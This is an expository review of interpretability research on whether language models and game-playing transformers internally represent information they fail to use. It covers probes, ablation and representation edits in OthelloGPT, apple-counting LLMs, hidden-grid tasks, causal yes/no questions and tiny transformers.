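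Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the labels "mine" and "yours" and the labels "black" and "white". But "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't make one number count towards black or white depending on another number. Someone who stopped at the first linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the network had no easily readable record of the board.

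### Removing the information

A successful probe shows that a researcher can read a property from the network, but the network may not use that information. To test whether it does, Harding defines an *ablate* intervention, which makes the property harder to read for every probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, while leaving readings of other properties roughly unchanged. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information.

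Suppose a probe assigns square E6 a 98% probability of being "mine" and 1% each of being "yours" or "empty", an uncertainty of about 0.16 bits. A complete ablation would leave each option at one third, raising the uncertainty to about 1.58 bits. The network's predictions should then become less certain for moves that depend on E6 and stay the same for other moves.

A common method is iterative null-space projection. The researcher trains a linear probe to detect a property, deletes the part of the state the probe reads, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until linear probes fail. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe can sometimes still read the property afterwards, in which case the network might be able to read it too.

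The method can also remove too much. Suppose BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". Deleting the information about which nouns are singular might also damage the information about how the words depend on one another, and either change could make BERT choose the wrong verb. Researchers can train further probes to check that the sentence structure can still be decoded. They can also delete a random part of the same size from the model's internal state and see whether that impairs the choice of verb as much.

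If performance doesn't suffer, the network may still have been using the information. It may have a back-up mechanism that takes over, or a second copy of the information somewhere the researcher didn't alter.

The closest thing to a removal test in Othello involves flipped discs. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also marks which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted this mark from one flipped disc, the network's predictions mostly matched a board on which that disc had kept its old colour. The predictions averaged 0.49 errors relative to that board, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction. However, removing a yes-or-no mark like this one is hard to distinguish from changing it to "no".

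### Replacing it

Replacing the information in a representation is a more demanding test than removing it, because the output has to change in a particular way, while almost any damage to a network can make its output worse. Harding calls this replacement a *modify* intervention, which moves the readings of all the plausible probes towards a chosen value without changing other properties.

Li and colleagues changed one square at a time by adjusting the network's state in small steps until the nonlinear probe read the new colour. If the network uses its record of the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. When five moves were legal there, for example, the researchers took the network's top five predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

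The edited network made an average of 0.12 errors in 1,000 positions that can arise in real games, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Another 1,000 positions could not arise in any legal game, so the network can't have memorised what to play in them. It averaged 0.06 errors in these with the edit and 2.59 without it.

The "mine" and "yours" labels make the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues just added a vector to the state at each layer:

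**x**′ = **x** + α**v**

Here **x** is the original state, **v** is the probe's direction for a label such as "mine" on E6, and α sets the size of the change. This change left an average of 0.10 errors when used to switch a disc's colour, and 0.02 when used to empty an occupied square.

Replacement can also show which squares matter for a given move. Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of its top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

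A network can undo an edit. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the disc's original colour because it still received information from before the change. The researchers therefore repeated each edit at every layer from the fourth to the last. If they had edited only one layer and seen no effect, they might have wrongly concluded that the network did not use its record of the board.

For failing models, the most important version of this test is Harding's *correct* intervention, which changes the encoded value to the true one. If the output improves, the state was misrepresenting the property. If the state already encoded the true value, the fault must be elsewhere.

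Activation patching changes a state without a probe, by copying in a state from another run. But Harding notes that it shows only what would have happened if the state had matched the one in the other run. The researcher has to assume that the other state was right and that the two didn't differ in some other relevant way. For example, copying a state from the apple prompt with commas into the one without them could bring over other effects of the commas along with the count.

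### Using it for another task

The transfer test checks whether a state is *flexibly* deployable, in Lepori and colleagues' sense. The Othello network isn't a good subject for this test because it has only one task. Still, one edit changes several predicted moves at once, which shows that more than one prediction uses the same record. Researchers could add a new output to the network and train it to count discs, but the added part might do the computation itself, just as an overpowered probe might.

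The closest substitute is the further training that Vafa and colleagues gave Othello models. Those models grouped boards by their legal moves, which suggests that they organise positions mainly for the task they first learned.

A researcher could test a representation properly in a general language model that could play Othello and answer questions about it. The researcher could find the internal state that records who owns E6 while the model lists legal moves, edit it to change the owner, and then make the same edit while the model works out who is ahead. Flipping one disc should change the difference between the players' totals by two. If the totals didn't change, the model might have a separate record for counting, so the researcher should also probe for E6's owner during the second task. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they altered features for adding 6 and 9, which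 changed the publication year the model predicted.

### How unified is the Othello network's board?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to compute which moves are legal. If this account were complete, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves.

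Nanda and colleagues found that the network often worked out all the legal moves before it had the whole board correct. This sometimes happened from about the thirtieth move and became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

The network seems to use shortcuts alongside its board record to find legal moves. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. But the board record still matters at that stage, because editing it in the second half of the game changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99.

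Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe later work by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, who called what the network had learned a "bag of heuristics". When a move traps discs, for example, one early-layer neuron fires and updates the board record to flip them. These partial rules help maintain a record of the board, so finding such rules doesn't show that there is no record.

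The network is also less reliable late in the game. Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes become less accurate towards the end. They couldn't tell whether the network uses shortcuts because its representation of the board gets worse, or whether the representation gets worse because the shortcuts are good enough.

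*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes the more favourable view that networks trained on Othello learn the rules and structure of the game instead of just memorising patterns. That view fits the network trained on random games fairly well, but it fits the one trained on championship games less well. A nonlinear probe reads about 90% of the board squares correctly from the championship network. Yet that network did worse than the other on Vafa and colleagues' consistency tests, and Cao and colleagues note that replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. A network can therefore have a fairly readable record of the board without using it consistently.

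### Positive results that mislead

A probe or an edit can pick out the wrong property if two properties usually occur together. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to separate legal moves from illegal ones. Late in an Othello game, a probe could do this quite well just by detecting whether the square is empty. They reduced this problem by separating illegal moves onto occupied squares from illegal moves onto empty squares that trap no opposing discs. They haven't yet tested whether changing the states these probes read would make the network play illegal moves.

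If two properties are always correlated in the data, no test on similar data can separate them. Harding thinks there may then be no fact about which of the two the state represents.

Edits can also push a state far outside its normal range, where a network may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the property being tested. This is a serious concern when the only effect of an edit is worse performance. It is less serious for the Othello edits, because a malfunctioning network would be unlikely to choose exactly the moves that are legal on an invented board. An edit of the same size in a random direction can serve as a control for this problem.

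More ambitious tests try to match a network to a complete algorithm. Suppose a researcher proposes that a model completes "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" by working out whether the giver was the first or second person named, then answering with the other one. To test this, the researcher trains a map that translates the model's internal state into new numbers, some of which stand for "first" or "second". The researcher replaces those numbers with the ones from another sentence, translates the result back into an internal state, and lets the model finish. The score is how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

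Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different states at every layer. An unrestricted map can then effectively run the algorithm itself, by identifying the input from the network's state, computing what the algorithm would do with it, and selecting a state that makes the network give that answer.

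The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be found with a practical amount of data. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on sentences like the one about the mango and tested them on new ones. The maps matched the algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random, and less well to trained models too small to do the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task. But some information probably isn't represented linearly, such as numbers placed around a circle, and there is no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. The Othello results don't depend much on this choice. The first edits used a nonlinear probe, but adding a single vector for each square worked just as well.

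### When a probe finds nothing

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows that a failed probe is hard to interpret. Sion tested whether a model choosing between two routes also represents the one it rejects. Each prompt described two routes through places with made-up names and gave the reward at the end of each route. Google's Gemma 4 31B had to answer A or B. It chose correctly in all 60 problems with short routes and in 48 of 60 with longer ones, so it could do the task.

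The probe read the model's internal state just before the answer and picked the second stop on the rejected route from six names. Each problem had a pair of versions, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both. Independent guesses would both be right about 2.8% of the time. Sion fixed the method and the pass mark before looking at the test data. The probe was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no internal states, scored 19.5%.

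The probe's failure to detect the route the model rejects isn't good evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Sion found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even names that the prompt linked directly to the model's choice, such as the first stop on the chosen route. The probe compared the model's state with a vector for each name taken out of context, and this comparison didn't work for made-up names. The states did contain readable information, since a simple linear probe could detect whether the model was about to answer A or B with 97% to 100% accuracy.

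Sion then used vectors for the names as they appeared in the prompt, and the score rose to about 69%. This result was also inconclusive, because only two names could be the second stop on a route, so a decoder that identified the one on the chosen route could get the other by elimination. A decoder built to do this scored 82%.

The final design removed this shortcut. The rejected route had two branches, and only one led to a reward. In the second version of each problem, the other branch led to the reward. The model's choice and the vectors for the two names were identical in both versions, so a decoder with only that information would give the same answer both times and be right half the time.

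Sion also required the probe to pass two checks on the chosen route. On the first attempt, the probe identified the first stop only 40% of the time, so Sion treated the null result as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, it identified the first stop 89% of the time and the rewarded branch of the chosen route 76% of the time. For the rejected route, it was right 52% of the time, which isn't significantly better than chance.

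This null result is much more informative than the first, but Sion still doesn't treat it as proof that there is no effect. The study tested one model with one kind of probe at one moment before the answer. When the rules in the prompt came in a different order, the same probe was right about the rejected route 70% of the time. The effect might also be real but small. Sion estimated that a follow-up with 600 new sets of problems would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage as small as the one observed, and decided not to run it.

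A rough calculation shows why the checks matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a representation is missing, and a 5% chance that a probe reports it when it is missing. If the probe would find a real representation 90% of the time, a null result raises the probability that it is missing to about 90%. If the probe would find one 20% of the time, a null result raises that probability to only about 54%.

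### What it takes to show a deficit

To show that a model fails because it lacks a representation, a researcher first needs a probe that can find that representation in a comparable model that succeeds. The two models should ideally have the same architecture and receive the same prompts, and the researcher should train a probe on each in the same way. If the probe finds the property only in the model that succeeds, bad probe design is a less likely explanation for not finding it in the other. Sion's checks on the chosen route are a weaker substitute, because a probe that can read one property may be unable to read another.

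The researcher should also try several decoders at different layers and token positions, and label the property in different ways. They can't try every possible decoder, and the result from Sutter and colleagues suggests that a flexible enough one will find almost anything in almost any network. A claim that the model has no representation of the board, for example, therefore has to be limited to a certain kind of decoder, preferably one that resembles what the later layers could compute.

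Finally, supplying the missing information should restore performance. If the model doesn't represent the property, there is no value to correct, so the researcher has to copy a suitable state from a successful run or train a small component to produce one. If the answers improve, the later layers can use the information when it is present. If they don't, the later layers may also be defective, or the researcher may have supplied the information in a form they can't use. Inserting a wrong value should produce the matching wrong answer, and a random change of the same size shouldn't improve the answers.

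A successful repair isn't proof on its own. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, measures the effect of an intervention by how much it reduces the error rate:

Δ = (error rate without the intervention) − (error rate with it)

If a model normally gets 40% of questions wrong, but only 10% after a repair to one stage, the drop in error rate, Δ, is 0.3. Boman calls this *stage sensitivity* and stresses that a positive value doesn't make that stage the only cause of the errors. A change early in the network alters everything after it, so the repair might compensate for a fault somewhere else. The repair therefore has to be paired with evidence from probes that the information was missing beforehand.

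Such a study could compare the two Othello networks. They have the same design, but the one trained on random games succeeds where the one trained on championship games sometimes fails. At the best layer, the nonlinear probe misread 1.7% of squares in the random-game network and 9.4% in the championship network. The championship network's record of the board therefore looks less accurate, although positions from expert games may be harder for the probe to read. Other probes, including linear ones for "mine" and "yours", would help to settle that.

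A repair experiment would start with positions where the championship network makes illegal moves. Researchers would correct the network's internal record of the squares that the probes read wrongly, then check whether its moves become legal. If they did, the illegal moves would come from an inaccurate record of the board rather than the lack of one. If the record was already right in those positions, the fault would be in how the network uses it.

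## When models fail, is the representation missing or unused?

The repair experiment proposed for the championship Othello network could show whether the network's record of the board is inaccurate or the network misuses an accurate one. In a language model, the representation a task needs may be missing, wrong, unstable, inert (present but with no effect on the answer) or overridden by a later part of the network. These failures should produce different test results.

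| Failure | What probes should find | What interventions should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No reasonable probe reads the property, though the same kind of probe works on a similar model that succeeds | Supplying a suitable state from a successful run corrects the answer |
| Wrong | Probes usually read the right value, but not on the questions the model fails | Changing the value to the true one corrects the answer |
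| Unstable | The right value appears at some points, then fades or changes although the facts haven't | Restoring the earlier value where the model needs it corrects the answer |
| Inert | The right value is there throughout | Changing the value has no effect on the answer, though it may affect another task |
| Overridden | The right value is there, and something later pushes the output away from it | Disabling the later component corrects the answer, which then follows changes to the value |

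Inert and overridden representations are easy to confuse. In both cases a probe reads the right value while the model gives the wrong answer, and editing the value may not change the answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to disable the component they suspect of interfering.

The diagnosis also depends on which representation is in question. A model might correctly represent the price of every item in a basket but have no representation of the total.

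### Hidden grids and lines

Lepori and colleagues based their claim about inert representations on a task that other researchers introduced in 2025. They randomly assigned 16 or 25 common, unrelated words to positions on a grid or a line. For a grid, the model read a random walk, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. For a line, it read randomly chosen pairs of neighbours. It never saw the layout. The open models in the study were Google's Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B.

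To check whether a model encoded the layout, the researchers averaged its internal states for each word over a window of 50 tokens and compared the averages in two ways. *Dirichlet energy* measures how similar the states for neighbouring words are:

energy = (sum of ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖² over neighbouring pairs) / (sum of ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖² over all pairs)

Here **h**ᵢ is the average state for word *i*. A 4-by-4 grid has 120 pairs of words, and 24 of them are neighbours. If the layout did not affect the states, the energy would be about 24/120, or 0.2. The energy falls as the states of neighbouring words become more alike.

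*Distance correlation* is the correlation, across all pairs of words, between how far apart two words' states are and how many steps separate the words in the layout. Energy generally fell and distance correlation rose as the models read more of the walk, although in some combinations of model and layout the structure appeared early and then degraded.

In the first experiment, the models had to predict the next word of the walk, and any neighbour of the last word counted as correct. In one version, the walk was part of the model's own unfinished reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to begin a new reply, which put several formatting tokens between the last word and the prediction. Models did well in the first version and badly in the second. The layout was about equally visible in their internal states in both versions,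 though slightly clearer in the second.

In the second experiment, the models had to learn a rule. After the walk, they received examples that paired each word with another at a fixed distance, such as the word two rows below it, and then had to complete a new pair. Because the words were arbitrary, a model could apply the rule properly only if it had worked out the layout.

The scores need a baseline, because a model can do fairly well on one-step rules by naming any word it has seen next to the given one. On a 16-word line, the rule "next word along" applies to the first 15 words. The first word has only one neighbour, so a guess is always right. The other 14 have two neighbours each, so a guess is right half the time. Guessing therefore succeeds (1 + 14 × ½) / 15, or 53.3%, of the time. On a 4-by-4 grid, it succeeds 33.3% of the time.

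The open models got about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid under both the one-step and two-step rules. The one-step score is only a little better than guessing. The two-step score is harder to explain by guessing, because words two rows apart never appear next to each other in the walk, and a model that took two random steps from the given word would land on the right one only about 11% of the time. So some information about the layout may have influenced the answers. However, the prompt contained six of the eight possible pairs, which would also have helped a model that worked by elimination.

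Difficulty learning rules from examples can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy was typically much higher when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, and some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid for both rules.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the model's states for the same words in the walk and in the examples. The layout was less visible in the examples, where the model had to learn the rule. They take this as evidence that the model wasn't deploying its representation. This finding also makes "inert" a less exact description, because the representation was partly missing where the model needed it.

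A more serious limitation is that the researchers didn't change any internal states. They call the representation inert because the structure was readable but the answers were poor. The same evidence would fit a representation that affected the answers but was too weak or inaccurate to make them right.

### Is the layout only a by-product?

Even in the version of the task that they passed, the models may not have used the grid in their internal states to predict the next word. Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler mechanism in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that applies the rule "if B followed A earlier, predict B the next time A appears". In a random walk, whatever followed a word earlier must be one of its neighbours, so this rule gives a valid answer without any map. Arditi reports that disabling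 the heads in these circuits made the model substantially worse at the task.

This would also explain the effect of the formatting tokens. An induction circuit looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text. If the walk ends several tokens before the model has to answer, the current token is a formatting marker, and the lookup won't produce a neighbour. The grid-like arrangement could be a side effect of attention. If each word's state picks up some information about the word before it, which is always a neighbour, then neighbours' states will become more alike.

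Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reproduced the map-like arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested whether that model uses it. They arranged 16 words both as a grid and as a ring, and paired prompts from the two layouts that ended with the same word. They copied the final internal state from the grid prompt into the model's run on the ring prompt. Doing this in late layers almost completely switched the model's preference from ring neighbours to grid neighbours.

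That result is weaker than it sounds, because a final state copied late enough already contains the prediction, however the model arrived at it. The patch also shifted predictions toward grid neighbours that had never followed the word in the ring prompt, but the copied state came from a prompt that may have contained those pairs.

In a second, more informative intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's states on grid and ring prompts, and added it to the states on new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference about 45% of the way towards the grid. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect, while adding a random vector of the same size or a vector calculated from shuffled labels did almost nothing. The intervention worked much less well for pairs of words the model hadn't seen together in the prompt.

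They conclude that copying and a representation of the layout operate together. One of their measures, a version of Dirichlet energy, doesn't fully fit this conclusion. It should fall as the layout emerges, but for the ring it rose from 0.785 to 0.828, even though the ring became visible in their plots.

These results concern predicting the next word immediately, which the models could do, so they don't contradict Lepori and colleagues. They suggest that the representation has some effect on the task that produced it. We don't yet know whether it has any effect on the rule-learning task. Adding the same kind of vector during that task would test this directly.

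### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on the same rules

Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule-learning task to four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several of them did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt gave the coordinates, both Gemini models scored at or near 100%, which shows that they could learn the rule.

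The researchers could not access these models' internal states, so they asked the two Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. Another copy of Gemini accepted any description that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places. The models did fairly well by this lenient standard but still missed some grids. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule moved from one position to another, improved their scores on the rules but did not make them perfect.

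The models may therefore have failed partly because they hadn't worked out the layout, in which case the representation was missing or incomplete. We can't tell from their outputs how often this happened, because a model might have had the layout internally but been unable to describe it.

Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it worse at predicting words and learning rules. But turning off Flash's reasoning sometimes made it much better, especially at predicting words on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that faulty written reasoning may have replaced a better internal representation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are now well behind the best models, so their scores are a poor guide to how a model released in late 2026 would do.

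### Does a late block overwrite the right count?

Venkatesh makes the stronger claim that, in the models that miscount apples, the right count is present from the first layer onwards and an MLP block near the end replaces it with a fixed wrong answer. If so, this is a clear case of an overridden representation.

The main evidence comes from linear probes trained to predict the number of apples from the internal state at the last token. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the count at every layer after the input. For counts from 3 to 15, this means a typical error of less than 0.4, so rounding would usually give the right number. Yet the model answered 8 for every count tested from 8 to 15.

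But the probes used only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, all with the same wording. Each extra apple added exactly one token, so a probe that detected only prompt length would have scored just as well. Testing each probe on a held-out prompt doesn't rule this out, because that prompt's length also matches its number of apples.

This concern is serious because the signal appears early. After one layer of attention, the last token's state can already reflect roughly what share of the prompt is apples, and that share rises with each apple added. Venkatesh's prompt with nine apples and a banana could help separate the explanations. Its list has ten words, so a probe that detects apples should read 9, while one that detects length should read 10.

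Applying the model's own output layer before the suspect block also doesn't recover the right count. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number entering layer 14 is 12 for every list of 8 to 15 items, including the ten apples, and the block changes it to 8 each time. For ten apples, the block therefore replaces one wrong answer with another, although the correct count might still be present in a form the output layer can't decode.

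If the block were overriding a correct count, disabling it should restore the right answer. Venkatesh replaced the block's output with zeros in both Llama models. In the 3B model, Venkatesh also tried replacing it with the block's average output on lists of different words.

| Apples | 1B, normal answer | 1B, block set to zero | 3B, block set to zero | 3B, block set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
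| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Disabling the block in the 1B model corrected none of the wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. The block clearly affects the model's answers, but there is little evidence that it hides a usable count. Replacing the block's usual output with an average in the 3B model gives better evidence of one. The answers were then right for 8, 9 and 11 apples and off by one for the others, so they followed the length of the list quite closely.

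New lines and vertical bars between the apples helped the 3B model as much as commas did, and with all three separators the late block pushed towards the right answer instead of away from it. Rewording the question also changed the answer, with five versions about the same ten apples producing 14, 10, 8, 10 and 8. In two of these versions, the leading number just before the late block was 10, but the final answer was 14 in one and 10 in the other, so the block must be responding to something besides that number.

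When Llama-3.2-3B fails on short lists separated by spaces, the count is thus plausibly represented but overridden. The same experiments don't rule out that Llama-3.2-1B fails because it doesn't represent the count.

### A limited supply of counts

Dai and Fan (2026) reach nearly the opposite diagnosis in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They think models count with a finite set of internal states, much as people count on their fingers, and start guessing when the states run out.

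Researchers asked 126 versions of language models, without tools, to count repeated letters separated by commas. They lengthened the list until a model's average error exceeded 5% of the list's length, and called the longest list the model could handle its counting capacity. Every model's capacity was far below the amount of text it could accept. Models typically followed the true count closely up to that capacity, then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when these were far from the true count, rather than making gradually larger errors.

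Under the 5% threshold, a model could be wrong by nearly 50 on average for lists of length 1,000 and still pass, so a high capacity doesn't prove exact counting. The sudden jump is better evidence that something stops working.

Dai and Fan examined Gemma 3 27B on a counting task. The model made its first error at 27 items, then began answering 60 and later 100. While it was answering correctly, its position along one direction in its internal states tracked the count almost perfectly. This relationship disappeared at the length where the answers went wrong. The model also stopped favouring the right number, even when the researchers supplied the beginning of the right answer.

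They then copied states between lists of different lengths. Replacing the states for the letters strongly changed the answer in the middle layers, around layer 31 of 62. Replacing just the last state before the answer had this effect only in late layers, from around layer 51. The model therefore seems to build up the count across the letters and later transfer it to the final position. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the count when it succeeds.

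The evidence that the count is missing when the model fails is less direct. The researchers fitted the direction only to lists that the model had counted correctly, so the model might still represent counts above 26 in another direction. They could check this by training new probes on the longer lists.

Dai and Fan also tried to repair failed counts by moving the final state along the direction to where the right count should have been. This didn't reliably help in 40 trials. If the count were simply missing, supplying it should have worked, but a position along one line may not be enough. They conclude that the model uses a richer representation than a single number.

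### How to decide between the two diagnoses

Both diagnoses could be right, because the studies used different models, separators and lengths. Venkatesh probed lists of at most 15 apples, while Gemma's first error came at 27 letters. Venkatesh also trained the probes on a range that included failures, whereas Dai and Fan fitted theirs only to successes, so the two methods could give opposite results even in the same model.

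Llama-3.2-3B would be a good model for a decisive experiment, since it fails on ten apples separated by spaces but succeeds with commas. Researchers could put instructions of varying lengths before the list so that prompt length no longer predicted the number of apples. They would train probes on both correct and incorrect runs, then test them with instruction lengths not used in training.

If the count is overridden, these probes should recover it correctly in the failed runs. Setting the late block to its average output should make the answers exactly right, and replacing the apples' states with those from a list of seven should then change the answer to 7. If the count is missing, the probes should fail once they can't infer it from length. Setting the block to its average output shouldn't make the answers reliably correct, but copying in states from a successful run with the same number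 of apples should.

The researchers could then lengthen the lists with commas until the model failed on those too, and repeat the tests. A late block might override the count on short lists with spaces, while on long lists with commas the model might fail to keep an accurate count.

### A readable answer behind a wrong "yes" or "no"

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar gap between probes and answers in questions about cause and effect. They tested nine models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 yes/no questions that had to be answered from short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

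The models answered correctly between 35% and 52.5% of the time, which is about chance or worse. A linear probe, trained only on stories that agreed with common sense, read the right answer from the internal state at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The gap was about as large in the biggest model as in the smaller ones.

Several controls support the probe results. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored only about 64% to 69%, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the real probes' much higher scores. Probes at two layers chosen in advance scored at least 91.9%, so the result didn't depend on picking the best layer afterwards. Converting the same intermediate states directly into a yes or no gave only 50% to 58% accuracy, so the model's own output layer could not yet decode the information that the probe detected at that stage.

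Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model uses this information. In Qwen2.5-7B, they removed the direction that separated a question from its reverse, such as "does A cause B?" from "does B cause A?". The difference between the model's predictions for the two questions shrank by 96%. Removing a direction derived from nonsense stories reduced the difference by 32%, and removing a random one barely changed it. So this direction affects how the model tells the questions apart, but pushing the model's internal state along it didn't reliably change the yes/no answers.

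Replacing the model's entire internal state at layer 27 with the state from a matching commonsense question worked better, correcting 57% of 42 wrong answers. However, the model has only 28 layers, so the replacement may mostly have carried over the other question's answer. The result isn't good evidence that the failed run had a usable answer of its own.

In a simpler test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% of the time when asked to choose between two labelled options, "A causes B" and "B causes A". The model could evidently infer the causal direction from the story and use it to answer. The two-option question may also be easier, because it offers only the two directions and never requires a "no" answer.

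Ding and Zhang acknowledge that in the main experiment the right answer was partly tied to the form of the question, so the probe may have scored better by detecting the form. They therefore rely more on stricter tests that separate direct causes from shared causes and correlations. Even in those tests, the probes didn't always generalise. In one, Qwen2.5-14B answered every question correctly while the probe was right only 8.3% of the time. A probe trained on one wording and tested on another averaged 67%.

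The models seem able to use their representation of causal direction to answer the two-option question, but they seem to leave it largely unused in ordinary yes/no answers. They can extract the direction from the story, though a critic could still reasonably object that the representation doesn't work for every phrasing of the question.

### All the facts and no solution

Reading every fact correctly doesn't guarantee that a model represents what follows from them. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed a set of cards to models that accept images. Each card gave an item's cost, weight, colour and type, and listed the items it was compatible with. In the hardest version, the model had to choose three of eight items that stayed within the budgets, met the colour and type requirements, and were all compatible. Only one of the 56 possible combinations was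 right.

Gemma 3 27B read every card correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but it chose a valid combination only 19.75% of the time. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so 5.75% of the time. Even when it saw the whole set, the smaller model answered every question about the individual cards correctly in 362 of 400 problems, yet it solved only 5.8% of those 362.

Finding the right cards wasn't the main obstacle either. When the researchers described the target items by their properties, four models found all of them between 66% and 97.5% of the time. Giving the models the facts as text usually helped, but Gemma 3 27B still solved only 33.5% of the problems.

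Dai and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the internal state whether a given item belonged to the solution. For eight items, the probes ranked an item in the solution above one outside it about 69% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes recovered some information about the solution, but far too little to identify the right three items reliably. The researchers also point out that the probes judged each item separately, so even good individual guesses may together exceed the budget. They do not conclude that the models had represented a complete solution.

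They also tried to repair failures by patching. They changed one card outside the solution so that its item looked attractive, with a low price and the required colour, but was incompatible with the others. They kept 99 four-item problems that Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved before the change and failed after it. During the failed run, they replaced the model's states for the whole prompt with its states from the original problem.

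Replacing the states at the first block corrected 96% of the failures, while using states from an unrelated problem corrected none. Replacement still corrected 88% at block 24, but by block 27 it corrected 3%, about the same as the unrelated states.

The result at the first block is close to what putting the original card back would produce, because the network has done almost no processing by then. It doesn't show that the failed run contained a hidden solution. The drop between blocks 24 and 27 shows when replacing the prompt's states stops being useful, which need not be where the error began. The drop probably occurs because the positions producing the answer already contain the necessary information from the prompt.

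The most natural reading is that the model had the facts but lacked a full representation of the solution. In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues showed that an ordinary program could solve difficult problems once it had the facts in a structured form. On this reading, whether the model "had the representation" depends on whether the question is about the cards or their combination.

### Two failures in tiny transformers

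Researchers can check every input when they study very small networks. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained networks with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters on a world with two objects, one on the left and one on the right. Each object had one of four colours and one of four shapes, which gives 256 possible scenes. The networks learned to answer three kinds of question and then had to answer a fourth kind they had never seen, about the shape of the object on the right.

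All the networks ended training at or below the 25% expected from guessing, although the input always determined the answer. The reason for the failure seemed to depend on how the network received the scene. In networks that read a description in words, a probe found a weak trace of the correct shape at the answer position early in training, but almost none by the end of training.

In other networks, which received the scene as a simple code, a probe could read the right-hand shape about 95% of the time, but the networks usually named the shape on the left. Ootani confirmed this by varying each shape. In one kind of network, the answer matched the left-hand shape 86% of the time and the right-hand shape only 22% of the time. On a question from training about the left-hand object, the answer matched the correct shape every time. The network had apparently reused a procedure it had already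 learned to answer the new question.

The contrast between a lost answer and an intact one is less striking given how the network received the scene. With the simple code, Ootani added the whole scene to the network's input at every position, including the one that produced the answer, so the right-hand shape was available there without any work by the network. With words, the network had to use attention to retrieve the shape from the description, and training had not rewarded it for doing that for this question. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard, the readable shape wouldn't count as a *learned* representation, since an equally simple function could read it from the input.

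In the second version of the paper, Ootani withdrew an earlier claim that some networks briefly answered the new questions better than chance. Ootani had picked each network's best moment in training, which makes even random variation look like success. The finding that the networks used the wrong object remains, and it matters for larger models because a probe with 95% accuracy may be reading something the researcher supplied and the network ignored.

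### How far do the results extend to frontier models?

These experiments show that a model can give a wrong answer even when it internally represents information that would have made the answer right. They don't show how often this happens in frontier models, because most of the internal evidence comes from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, on problems chosen because the models fail them.

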